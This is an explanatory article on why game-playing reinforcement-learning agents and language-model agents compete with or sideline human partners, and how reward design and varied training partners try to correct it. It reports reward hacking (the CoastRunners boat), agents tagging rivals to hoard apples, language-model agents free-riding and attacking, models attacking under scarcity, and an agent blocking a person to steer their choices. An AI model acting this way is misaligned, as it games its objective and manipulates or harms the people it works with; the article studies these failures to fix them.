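# Why a game-playing AI trained to maximise score can compete with its human partner, and how reward design tries to correct it

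## Game score, reward and what a helper is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers. Games suit this method because they already have a score, and programs trained this way have reached the level of strong human players in Go, *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*. Developers have since begun to put such programs on the same team as people, who do not always enjoy it. A program that plays very well may pick up the supplies its partner was walking towards, block a narrow passage, or finish the whole task alone. This behaviour comes from what designers reward and how they run the training, not from an instruction to compete, so designers can at least try to correct it.

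### How the learning works

The learning program is the *agent*. Everything it interacts with, including other players, is its *environment*. At each step of play, the agent observes the *state* of the game (positions, health, time left), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The game then moves to a new state. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the reward, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability.

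Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less. For an agent at step *t* it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin worth one point adds 1 to the return if the agent's next action collects it, 0.81 if the third action does, and about 0.59 if the sixth does. Discounting therefore favours collecting points sooner, even in a game without a clock.

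The training algorithm runs a very large number of games and adjusts the network so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more likely. If the reward function has no term for whether the partner has anything to do, training will not discourage a policy that leaves the partner idle, as long as this does not lower the return.

### The score as a stand-in

Designers usually care about the agent's behaviour rather than the reward itself. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the designer writes a reward function so that an agent maximising it will accomplish what the designer wanted. For example, a designer who wants short routes through a maze gives −1 for every step. This works only if the behaviour with the highest return is the behaviour the designer had in mind. In chess this is easy enough to arrange,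 with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But if the designer adds points for capturing pieces, the agent may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses games.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of this sort, in an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a wide circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20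 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Google DeepMind (2020) treated the targets as a case of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and pointed out that these rewards can change which policy is best. Because the targets counted towards the score, circling was the better policy, and a stronger learning algorithm would presumably have found the lagoon sooner. Collecting reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose is called *reward hacking*.

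A *score maximiser* is an agent whose only reward is the game's own score or win signal. The boat was one, and it disrupted only the race and some other boats. A score maximiser with a human partner can spoil the game for its own teammate.

### Helpers and competitors

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of the team battle game *Honor of Kings*, gives a very simple example. An agent and a person stand on opposite sides of an obstacle, and their task is to obtain a coin. Either player can take the coin, but only the agent can move the obstacle. The team can complete the task in two ways. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person, pass through and take the coin, or it can pull the obstacle to its own side, which lets the person through to take the coin.

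Suppose the coin is worth one point. What each player receives then depends on how the designer shares out the score:

| What the agent does | Separate scores | Shared team score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the obstacle alone | agent 0, person 0 | agent 0, person 0 |
| Pushes it and takes the coin | agent 1, person 0 | agent 1, person 1 |
| Pulls it, and the person takes the coin | agent 0, person 1 | agent 1, person 1 |

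An agent that maximises score pushes when players have separate scores, but when they share a score, the reward gives it no reason to prefer either method. Gao and colleagues call such agents "self-centered". The term refers to their objective, which counts the task reward and leaves out what the person wanted from the game.

It is safer to define the roles by effects than by intent, because the agent that pushes the obstacle may have no representation of a rival and may register the person only as a moving shape. A *helper* is an agent whose actions let its partner achieve more, judged by the partner's own goals. A *competitor* is an agent whose actions reduce what its partner achieves or could achieve, whatever the cause.

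The words "could achieve" matter here because the person would also have ended with nothing if the agent had stood still. The push takes away the possibility of getting the coin. Before the push, the agent could still have pulled the obstacle aside to let the person reach the coin, but afterwards there is no coin to reach.

The partner's "own goals" matter just as much. If the partner only cares that the team gets the coin soon, they will be happy with the push, and the agent is a helper. If they wanted to take the coin themselves, the same push makes the agent a competitor. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the agent is helping or competing.

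Game theorists classify games by how the players' rewards relate. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's equal loss, so helping the opponent lowers a player's own reward. In a *common-payoff game*, all players on a team receive the same reward, as in the right-hand column of the table. In a *mixed-motive game*, the rewards partly agree and partly conflict. The coin example with separate scores is a mixed-motive game because neither player gains from leaving the obstacle where it is, but their rewards conflict over who gets the coin.

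According to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two players have a common objective only if they rank all the outcomes identically. Two agents that both want a prize only one of them can win don't meet this condition, even though their objectives match. The paper adds that people rarely meet it. Two players on a sports team both want to win the match, but each may also care who scores the winning point. A designer can give two programs exactly the same goal, but when one of the players is a person, the designer controls only the program's goal. A game that is common-payoff in the code may therefore be mixed-motive for the person playing it.

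### Three gaps between intention and behaviour

Different faults can lead an agent to take a coin that a person wanted. The reward function may have counted coins and ignored who took them. It may have favoured the person, but the agent learned to pursue something else. Or the agent may have learned to pursue the right reward but wrongly predicted that the person was not coming. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the fixes have little in common.

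A reward is faulty when it doesn't match what the designer wanted, as in the boat race, and the remedy is to write a better one. Most proposals for turning score maximisers into helpers do this by adding a term to the reward function for the partner's score, goal or freedom to act.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but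 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

In *CoinRun*, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved behaviour and very nearly solved the problem. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that a few unusual levels are not guaranteed to be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour in 1 percent of training levels. An agent that follows the substitute everywhere loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore stop at the wrong goal. The paper's alternative is to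 have an adversary keep choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned. In theory this removes the shortfall, up to a small margin of error. In the paper's grid-world experiments it made agents more robust but did not correct all of them, and it relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels where the two goals differ.

An agent can learn to follow its partner instead of pursuing the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot because doing so worked. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards. This is a problem for anyone building a helper,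 because copying the partner and serving the task can look alike as long as every training partner is competent.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them on one object first and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A developer who trains an agent to maximise score and then trains it to help is also teaching two goals in sequence, so some of the agent's tendency to pursue score might persist. This is a conjecture, since the mazes contained no partner, but it is worth testing.

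A team whose members share exactly the same goal can still fail if they wrongly predict what their partners will do. Driving on either side of the road, for example, is safe if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, already an old language model at the time. They fine-tuned one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Although both copies had the goal of clearing the road, the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

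Agents that play with people face this problem constantly, because designers often train them by *self-play*, with copies of themselves in the other roles, and people do not play like the copies. Much of the evidence comes from *Overcooked*, a cooperative game in which players prepare meals in a cramped kitchen. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) played successfully with people without training on human data, but it could adapt to new teammates only if they behaved much like those in its training. The researchers also had to slow the agent down, because it acted on every one of the game's ten steps a second, whereas people manage three or four actions a second.

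More varied training helps agents coordinate with new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents with many different partners across many different kitchens. When separately trained agents were paired in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, those trained in a single kitchen failed, while those trained with both kinds of variety did best. The latter also did best in the five standard kitchens when paired with *human models*, programs that imitate human play.

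## Competition that comes from scoring each player separately

The most direct way to make an agent compete is to reward each player only for its own points and make those points scarce. If getting the other player out of the way lets the agent collect more, training will favour any action that does so.

### Gathering and the tagging beam

This finding goes back to Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their game *Gathering* puts two players on a grid with some apples. An apple gives 1 point to whoever takes it and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam in the direction they face, and two hits "tag" the other player, which removes it from the game for a set time. Tagging does not itself change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to get more of the apples.

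Each agent learned from its own reward alone. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often the agents fired. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or tagged players stayed out for a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or tagged players returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

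A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose one apple appears every two steps, and one player alone could just manage to collect them all. Two players who share equally get 0.25 apples per step each. If one spends four steps chasing and tagging the other, it misses out on 4 × 0.25 = 1 apple, but its rival is removed for 25 steps. During that time the tagger collects 0.5 apples per step instead of 0.25, which gives it an extra 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 apples and a net gain of 5.25.

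The rival ends up 5.25 apples behind, because it picks up the one apple the tagger missed and then loses 6.25. The pair collects 14.5 apples over the 29 steps with or without the attack, so the attack can't be detected from the total.

With plentiful apples, tagging only wastes time. Suppose one apple appears every step, and a player can still collect only one every two steps. Both players now work at full speed, and removing one does nothing for the other. In general, if the agent collects *p* apples per step while sharing and *a* per step alone, a chase of *c* steps that removes the rival for *N* steps changes its total by

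$$N(a-p) - c\,p$$

| Apples appearing per step | Each player's rate when sharing | Tagger's rate alone | Cost of the chase | Gain while the rival is out | Net result for the tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.25 | +5.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.125 | +1.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In this example, tagging stops producing a net gain at about 0.86 apples per step. The gain also depends on how long the tagged player is removed. In the scarcest case, a 5-step removal would produce a net gain of only a quarter of an apple. The example ignores the possibility that the rival fires back.

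It also ignores discounting, which matters because the agent gives up apples during the chase and collects the extra ones later. In the scarcest case, tagging brings a net gain of about 4.4 apples with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.7 with 0.9, but a net loss with 0.8. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that trained agents attacked more readily when they gave more weight to the future, except where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

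Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills involved, since hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples. In their second game, *Wolfpack*, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because hunting together was the harder skill. A capture in that game rewards every wolf near the prey, and the reward is larger when both wolves are there. Greater capability therefore lets agents learn harder ways of raising their return, including harder ways of getting rid of a rival, but it doesn't make them more hostile in general.

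The researchers then matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other. In most of the settings that posed a social dilemma, the payoffs formed a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Attacking helps even against an aggressive player because two aggressive players take turns being alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets them to itself.

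The researchers built *Gathering* to study conflict over resources, and neither agent was meant to help the other. The experiment shows how this incentive affects a learning agent, but not how often deployed helpers compete with their users. That depends on how designers reward the helpers and whether they and their users need the same scarce resources. A developer could still recreate the conditions by accident, for example by training an agent on its own score in a team game and then pairing it with a person who needs the same ammunition.

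### Harm without an attack

An agent can also leave its partner worse off without touching it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two five-player games that researchers still use.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and each round starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns no points, while the agents that stay behind get the apples. An agent that stays in the field and relies on the others to clean is *free-riding*.

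In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples still hang nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 percent chance of growing a new apple if at least three remain within two squares. The chance is 2 percent with two apples, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none. Taking the last apple in a patch therefore earns a player one point but ends the supply for everybody until the next round, so a partner who was leaving those apples to multiply gains nothing by waiting.

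Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach good outcomes in either game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) had already tracked this failure during training in an earlier version of *Harvest*. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but agents in a group became so efficient at collecting apples that they stripped the map. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

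Then the agents began to tag each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Because some agents were always out of the game, the apples had time to recover, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, that agent drove the others out of a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than they did. The group's total can evidently rise while attacks increase and while one agent shuts out the rest.

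Newer learning algorithms have not removed the problem. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used current method, on *Cleanup*, *Harvest* and a game in which some players must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others leave. In all three games, the best agents with some concern for others' outcomes collected more reward in total than agents that pursued only their own. But the set-ups with the highest totals often left one agent with almost nothing.

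### Language models in the same games

A language model can play these games without training on them, because the designer can state the objective in the instructions. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its versions of *Cleanup* and *Harvest* have hidden rules that players must work out, such as which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and kept notes from one trial to the next. The instructions told each agent that only its own apples counted towards its score, and the agents could not talk to each other.

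In the cleaning game, the work fell to fewer agents over time in nearly every team. This could be specialisation or free-riding, so the researchers also measured the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their scores high, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. In one trial with five copies of GPT-6-Luna, one agent ate 39 apples without ever firing its cleaning beam, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. One free-rider wrote in its note for the next trial, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

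In the harvesting game, every team ran out of apples before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 13.5 points per agent against 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8 and 10 for the rest, because its agents often waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage and left some to regrow. But even these agents became less patient after the second trial, writing in their notes that others would strip the patches anyway. Some agents also attacked other players with a beam that sends a player back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. The log of one GPT-6-Sol agent records three such hits from two other players in the first 40 steps.

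Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, the Claude agent took on a growing share of the work while two others almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the harvesting game, one patient agent could not save the apples from four impatient ones, and it soon gave up. The researchers used only three maps per game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern.

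A person paired with an assistant would be in a group of two, where the incentive to act selfishly can be weaker. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in groups of 64, across three games about shared costs or resources. Groups of four did substantially better in two of the three games. This is to be expected, since an agent in a small group bears more of the damage it causes.

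An agent still benefits from free-riding if its partner is conscientious. Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In the cleaning game, a selfish agent among four cooperative ones earned more than a fifth cooperator would have. If nobody else cleaned, however, an agent did better by cleaning, because otherwise no apples grew. If this carries over to pairs, a selfish agent would leave the work to a diligent person but do its share if the person were lazy.

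Scarcity can lead language models to attack even when nobody gives them a score to maximise. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and no source of more. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent, while two Claude models never did. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 percent. The models are old and the percentages are consistent with about six trials each, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They still suggest that wording and the choice of model can matter as much as the shortage itself.

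### What feedback about the group changes

An agent that receives only its own score cannot tell whether a poor result came from too little cooperation or from something else. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested whether more information helps. A language model wrote a program to control all ten players in *Gathering* or *Cleanup*, then revised it three times using feedback on its performance. In one condition, the feedback was only the average reward per player. In the other, it also included four measures of the group: total reward per step, equality, how late in the game players were still collecting apples, and how many players were free to act. In both conditions, the model was instructed to maximise reward per player.

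In *Cleanup*, the extra measures raised total reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were only three runs of each kind and their results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and the average alone doesn't show which. Apples run out early when there are too few, while rewards become very unequal when there are too many, because the cleaners give up reward to do work that benefits the harvesters.

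*Gathering* has no such ambiguity, and total reward there was nearly the same in both conditions, but the programs could treat other players differently. One written from the average reward alone had rules for chasing and finishing off wounded opponents, while one written with the group measures divided the map into territories and never fired.

Gallego (2026) cautions in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* that one program runs every player, so cooperation here is a scheduling problem and no player has to resist a temptation. The paper also shows how much the choice of target matters. A second AI system redesigned the instructions, feedback and tools of the program-writing model. When its target was the total reward in *Cleanup*, the best programs scored 0.55 for equality, where 1 means equal rewards. When its target was the reward of the worst-off player, it had the players take turns cleaning,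 which raised equality to 0.98 and lowered the total reward by only about 1 percent.

Information can have the opposite effect on agents that each pursue their own score. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how much ten copies of a small language model could see of what the others had done in earlier rounds. When individual and group interests broadly agreed, seeing more helped or made no difference. In a game where each agent could enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it, free-riding spread when agents saw more, and the group did best when agents could not see each other's individual choices. They tested only one model, but the notes from the cleaning game fit this pattern, since agents that left the cleaning to others had often watched them do it.

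## Why a shared team score can still sideline the human partner

One obvious fix is to score the players together, so that every apple in the *Gathering* example counts for both. If an agent then drives its partner away, the pair's total stays the same. The agent therefore has no reason to attack, but it also has no reason to avoid attacking or to leave its partner anything to do.

Sharing the score leaves two problems unsolved. The reward still omits anything the person wants from the game besides points, and self-play still prepares the agent for a partner that plays exactly as it does. These problems need different solutions, and nearly all the research has focused on the partners the agent trains with.

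### What the team score leaves out

Suppose an agent and its human teammate each receive a reward of 1 if their team wins a match and 0 if it loses. During the match, a resource appears that either of them could take. It raises the team's chance of winning by 3 percentage points if the agent takes it and by 2 if the person does, because the agent will make better use of it. The agent takes the resource because doing so raises their expected reward more, even though the two aren't competing for points.

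The agent also takes the resource every time, rather than three times out of five, because training keeps shifting the policy towards the action with the higher return, even when the difference is small. If ten such resources appear in a match and their effects add up, the agent takes all ten and raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points. An even split would raise it by 25. The person might gladly give up those 5 points to have half the resources, but the reward function doesn't include that preference. To change the agent's choice, the designer would have to give the agent an extra reward of more than 0.01 for each resource the person gets.

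Whether the agent takes the resource depends on who plays better. If the person could get 3 points from it and the agent only 2, the same reward would make the agent leave it alone. Agents trained this way therefore take the most from beginners, who may want the practice, and take more from everyone as the agents improve.

### Weak opponents and weak partners

The figure of 2 points for the person is a prediction about how they will play, but an agent trained by self-play has only played with copies of itself. This matters much less in competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why using two tiny games in which the agent moves first and a person replies.

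In the zero-sum game, the agent assumes the person will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, so it picks the move that guarantees at least 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent assumes its partner will choose the best reply for both of them, so it picks the move that can lead to 8 points. The person again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

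The same holds more generally. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the agent's payoff when it plays *a* and the other player replies with *b*. The agent plans for

$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b) \quad \text{(zero-sum)} \qquad\qquad \max_a \max_b u(a,b) \quad \text{(common-payoff)}$$

In a zero-sum game, an agent playing the ideal strategy gets at least its planned payoff, however its opponent replies. Training only approximates that strategy, so the guarantee is looser in practice. In a common-payoff game, an unexpected reply from the partner can only leave the team with the same payoff or less. This difference helps explain how agents that had never played with people could beat experts at Go and still make poor teammates. People had also played successfully alongside OpenAI Five's *Dota 2* agents, though Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was due more to the agents' individual skill than to coordination.

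### Testing the argument in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked* to test this. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve gives both players 20 points. The game has five kitchens that pose different problems. One is so cramped that players easily collide, one is a ring where they have to agree on a direction, and one divides the players so that neither can serve a soup alone.

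For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They split the recordings in two and trained a human model on each half to copy the recorded actions. One model served as a training partner for an agent, and the other stood in for people during testing.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in for a human partner. They struggled to match even an agent that imitated human play. Training in a population of three agents gave much the same result. The agent trained with a human model did much better than either, even though that model was crude.

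The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of its two rivals in the others. Its overall lead over both rivals was statistically significant. The analysis excluded 41 games that were faulty or in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

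The gaps were also smaller with real people than with the stand-in, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept trying to carry soup along one route even when someone was standing in it. People worked this out and kept clear. The team's score went up only because people had adapted to the agent's habits.

### What partners run into

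The resulting behaviour takes several forms, and either fault can produce it.

An agent may compete with its human teammate for resources, such as a monster in *Honor of Kings* or a pot in *Overcooked*. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used an *Overcooked* kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup, but tomatoes took much more walking. When a person began a tomato soup, agents trained on the game's reward often added an onion, which made the soup worthless. They never added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes.

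An agent may ignore chances to work with its human partner. In a cooking game, a player who puts an onion on a counter gives the other player the chance to pick it up and cook it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents used such chances when playing with 31 students. Four types of agent left 70 to 98 percent of these chances unused when either player could do the whole job alone, and 37 to 41 percent when neither could.

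These figures may overstate how often agents ignored people, because an onion on a counter is not always meant for the agent. But Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner whose role was to put onions on the counter for them. The agents ignored 76 to 100 percent of those onions, and two of the four types of agent scored nothing. A reward for soup favours using those onions, so the fault here lay in the training.

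The team score often doesn't show whether the human partner has been sidelined. In the kitchen that required cooperation, the correlation between a team's score and its number of useful hand-offs was 0.81, but it was only 0.19 where cooperation was optional. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing kitchens where players need each other to score well. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), for example, used only layouts of this kind.

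An agent can also sideline its partner by doing the whole task itself. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, Biswas and colleagues paired one type of agent with a copy of itself, and the pair scored 60 points without passing any items to each other. Passing onions over the counter would have been quicker, but it only works if the other player picks them up. Early in training neither copy does, so passing looks like wasted effort and both learn to work alone. One human participant in Strouse, McKee and colleagues' *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) found it difficult when partners "did not work on the same goal together but acted independently".

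An agent can also leave the work to its partner. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent human model from the start, some never learned to play well and let the model earn the points. An agent with a shared reward gets 20 points for a soup even if it did nothing to make it, so it is hard to work out whose action caused the reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Because the team score is the same whoever does the work, training can produce an agent that does all of it or almost none.

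An agent can block its partner's path by accident. In Carroll and colleagues' ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. An agent can also learn to block people because doing so earns more reward. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave double reward for soups made only of tomatoes. They trained an agent on recorded games in which one player knew about this bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The agent learned to estimate its partner's current strategy from their recent moves and used that estimate to choose its own actions.

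In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until the person turned towards the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work. Ten people played 30 games with agents of this kind, and the teams scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. Part of that rise is expected because the pots start empty. When Hong and colleagues replaced the person with a script that always fetched onions, the agent lost its advantage over agents trained in other ways, which is better evidence that it had been changing people's behaviour.

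As with the coin behind the obstacle, whether the agent helped depends on what the person wanted, which here could be a high score or onion soup. The reward also didn't depend on how the agent steered people. In another experiment by the same researchers, an agent put a plate down next to its partner, who then dropped an onion and went to serve the soup. This is a much more pleasant way to be influenced, but the agent used it because it raised the score. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use such influence to make people do worse.

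### Training with varied partners

The natural remedy for an agent that has trained only with itself is to train it with others. Carroll and colleagues used a model of human play for this, which requires recordings of people playing. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues showed that the recordings were unnecessary. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they develop different ways of playing. The researchers save three versions of each agent, from before training, about halfway through and at the end. They then train a new agent with all 96 as partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

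With a human model as partner, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the agent had trained with unskilled versions of its partners as well as finished ones, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished partners alone. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model, and people preferred it to all three. It also moved around more than the others in most kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck against people less often.

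Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether their human model helped because it resembled people or merely because it exposed the agent to more situations. They thought the second explanation unlikely, but the success of Fictitious Co-Play suggests that variety accounts for much of the benefit.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts more than 700 papers that use *Overcooked* to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, almost all of them about covering the range of possible partners. Recent methods also try to help the agent recognise its partner's type, prepare it for partners who adapt, or vary the kitchen.

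*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* takes the approach of recognising the partner. The researchers record games between many agents and train a network to summarise each player's behaviour in a few numbers. They sort these summaries into *K* clusters, each representing a type of partner, and train the agent to play with every type. In a new game, the agent gives each type *c* a weight $w_c$, which it updates after every action its partner takes:

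$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

$p_c$ is the probability that type *c* would have taken that action, $\tilde{w}_c$ is the weight after rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose there are two types with equal weights, and the partner takes an action that one type would take with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The second formula then moves them slightly back towards equal, giving 0.77 and 0.23 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Because no type's weight falls to zero, the agent can change its guess quickly if the person changes strategy halfway through a game.

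In a study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of two rival agents. People also rated it higher for smooth teamwork and trust than the simpler rival, which was trained with a varied population but without the guessing. But it did worse than that rival when the researchers paired each with other programs in a kitchen where neither player could work alone. The researchers think many of its training partners played too badly for the team to earn much reward there, which left the agent with little to learn from.

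Unlike people, the partners in most such training do not adapt. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains in layers. It first trains a set of agents to adapt to simple hand-written partners that each stick to one recipe. It then freezes those adaptive agents and uses them as partners for the final agent. Freezing matters because agents that learn together can develop private signals. In a game where two players had to settle on one of three salads without talking, agents trained together succeeded every time with their own partners but only 18.75 percent of the time with unfamiliar ones.

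In a study with 25 people, teams with the NestRL agent completed 79.6 percent of their salads, compared with 52 percent for teams with the strongest rival agent. The NestRL teams' success rate also rose over successive games, while the rate with the rival agent stayed flat. People rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive. The study was small and the difference in success was only moderately significant (p = 0.024), but the rising success rate is consistent with the agent and the person adapting to each other.

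*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the state of the game one step ahead, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents in two kitchens it had never seen, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens. People found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it interfered with them less.

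Training with varied partners can also reduce collisions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a range of imperfect partners and tested them with 40 people. There were fewer collisions per soup delivered, and the teamwork was smoother. Together, these studies give good evidence that the choice of training partners matters and that researchers can correct much of the damage self-play does, though most of the evidence comes from short games in small cartoon kitchens.

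### Why better training partners leave the reward unchanged

In outline, all these methods train a policy $\pi$ to achieve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{partner} \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the range of training partners, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions in state $s_t$, and *R* is the shared reward. The methods widen $\mathcal{P}$ or help the agent work out which kind of partner it has drawn from it. None of them adds the person's own aims to *R*.

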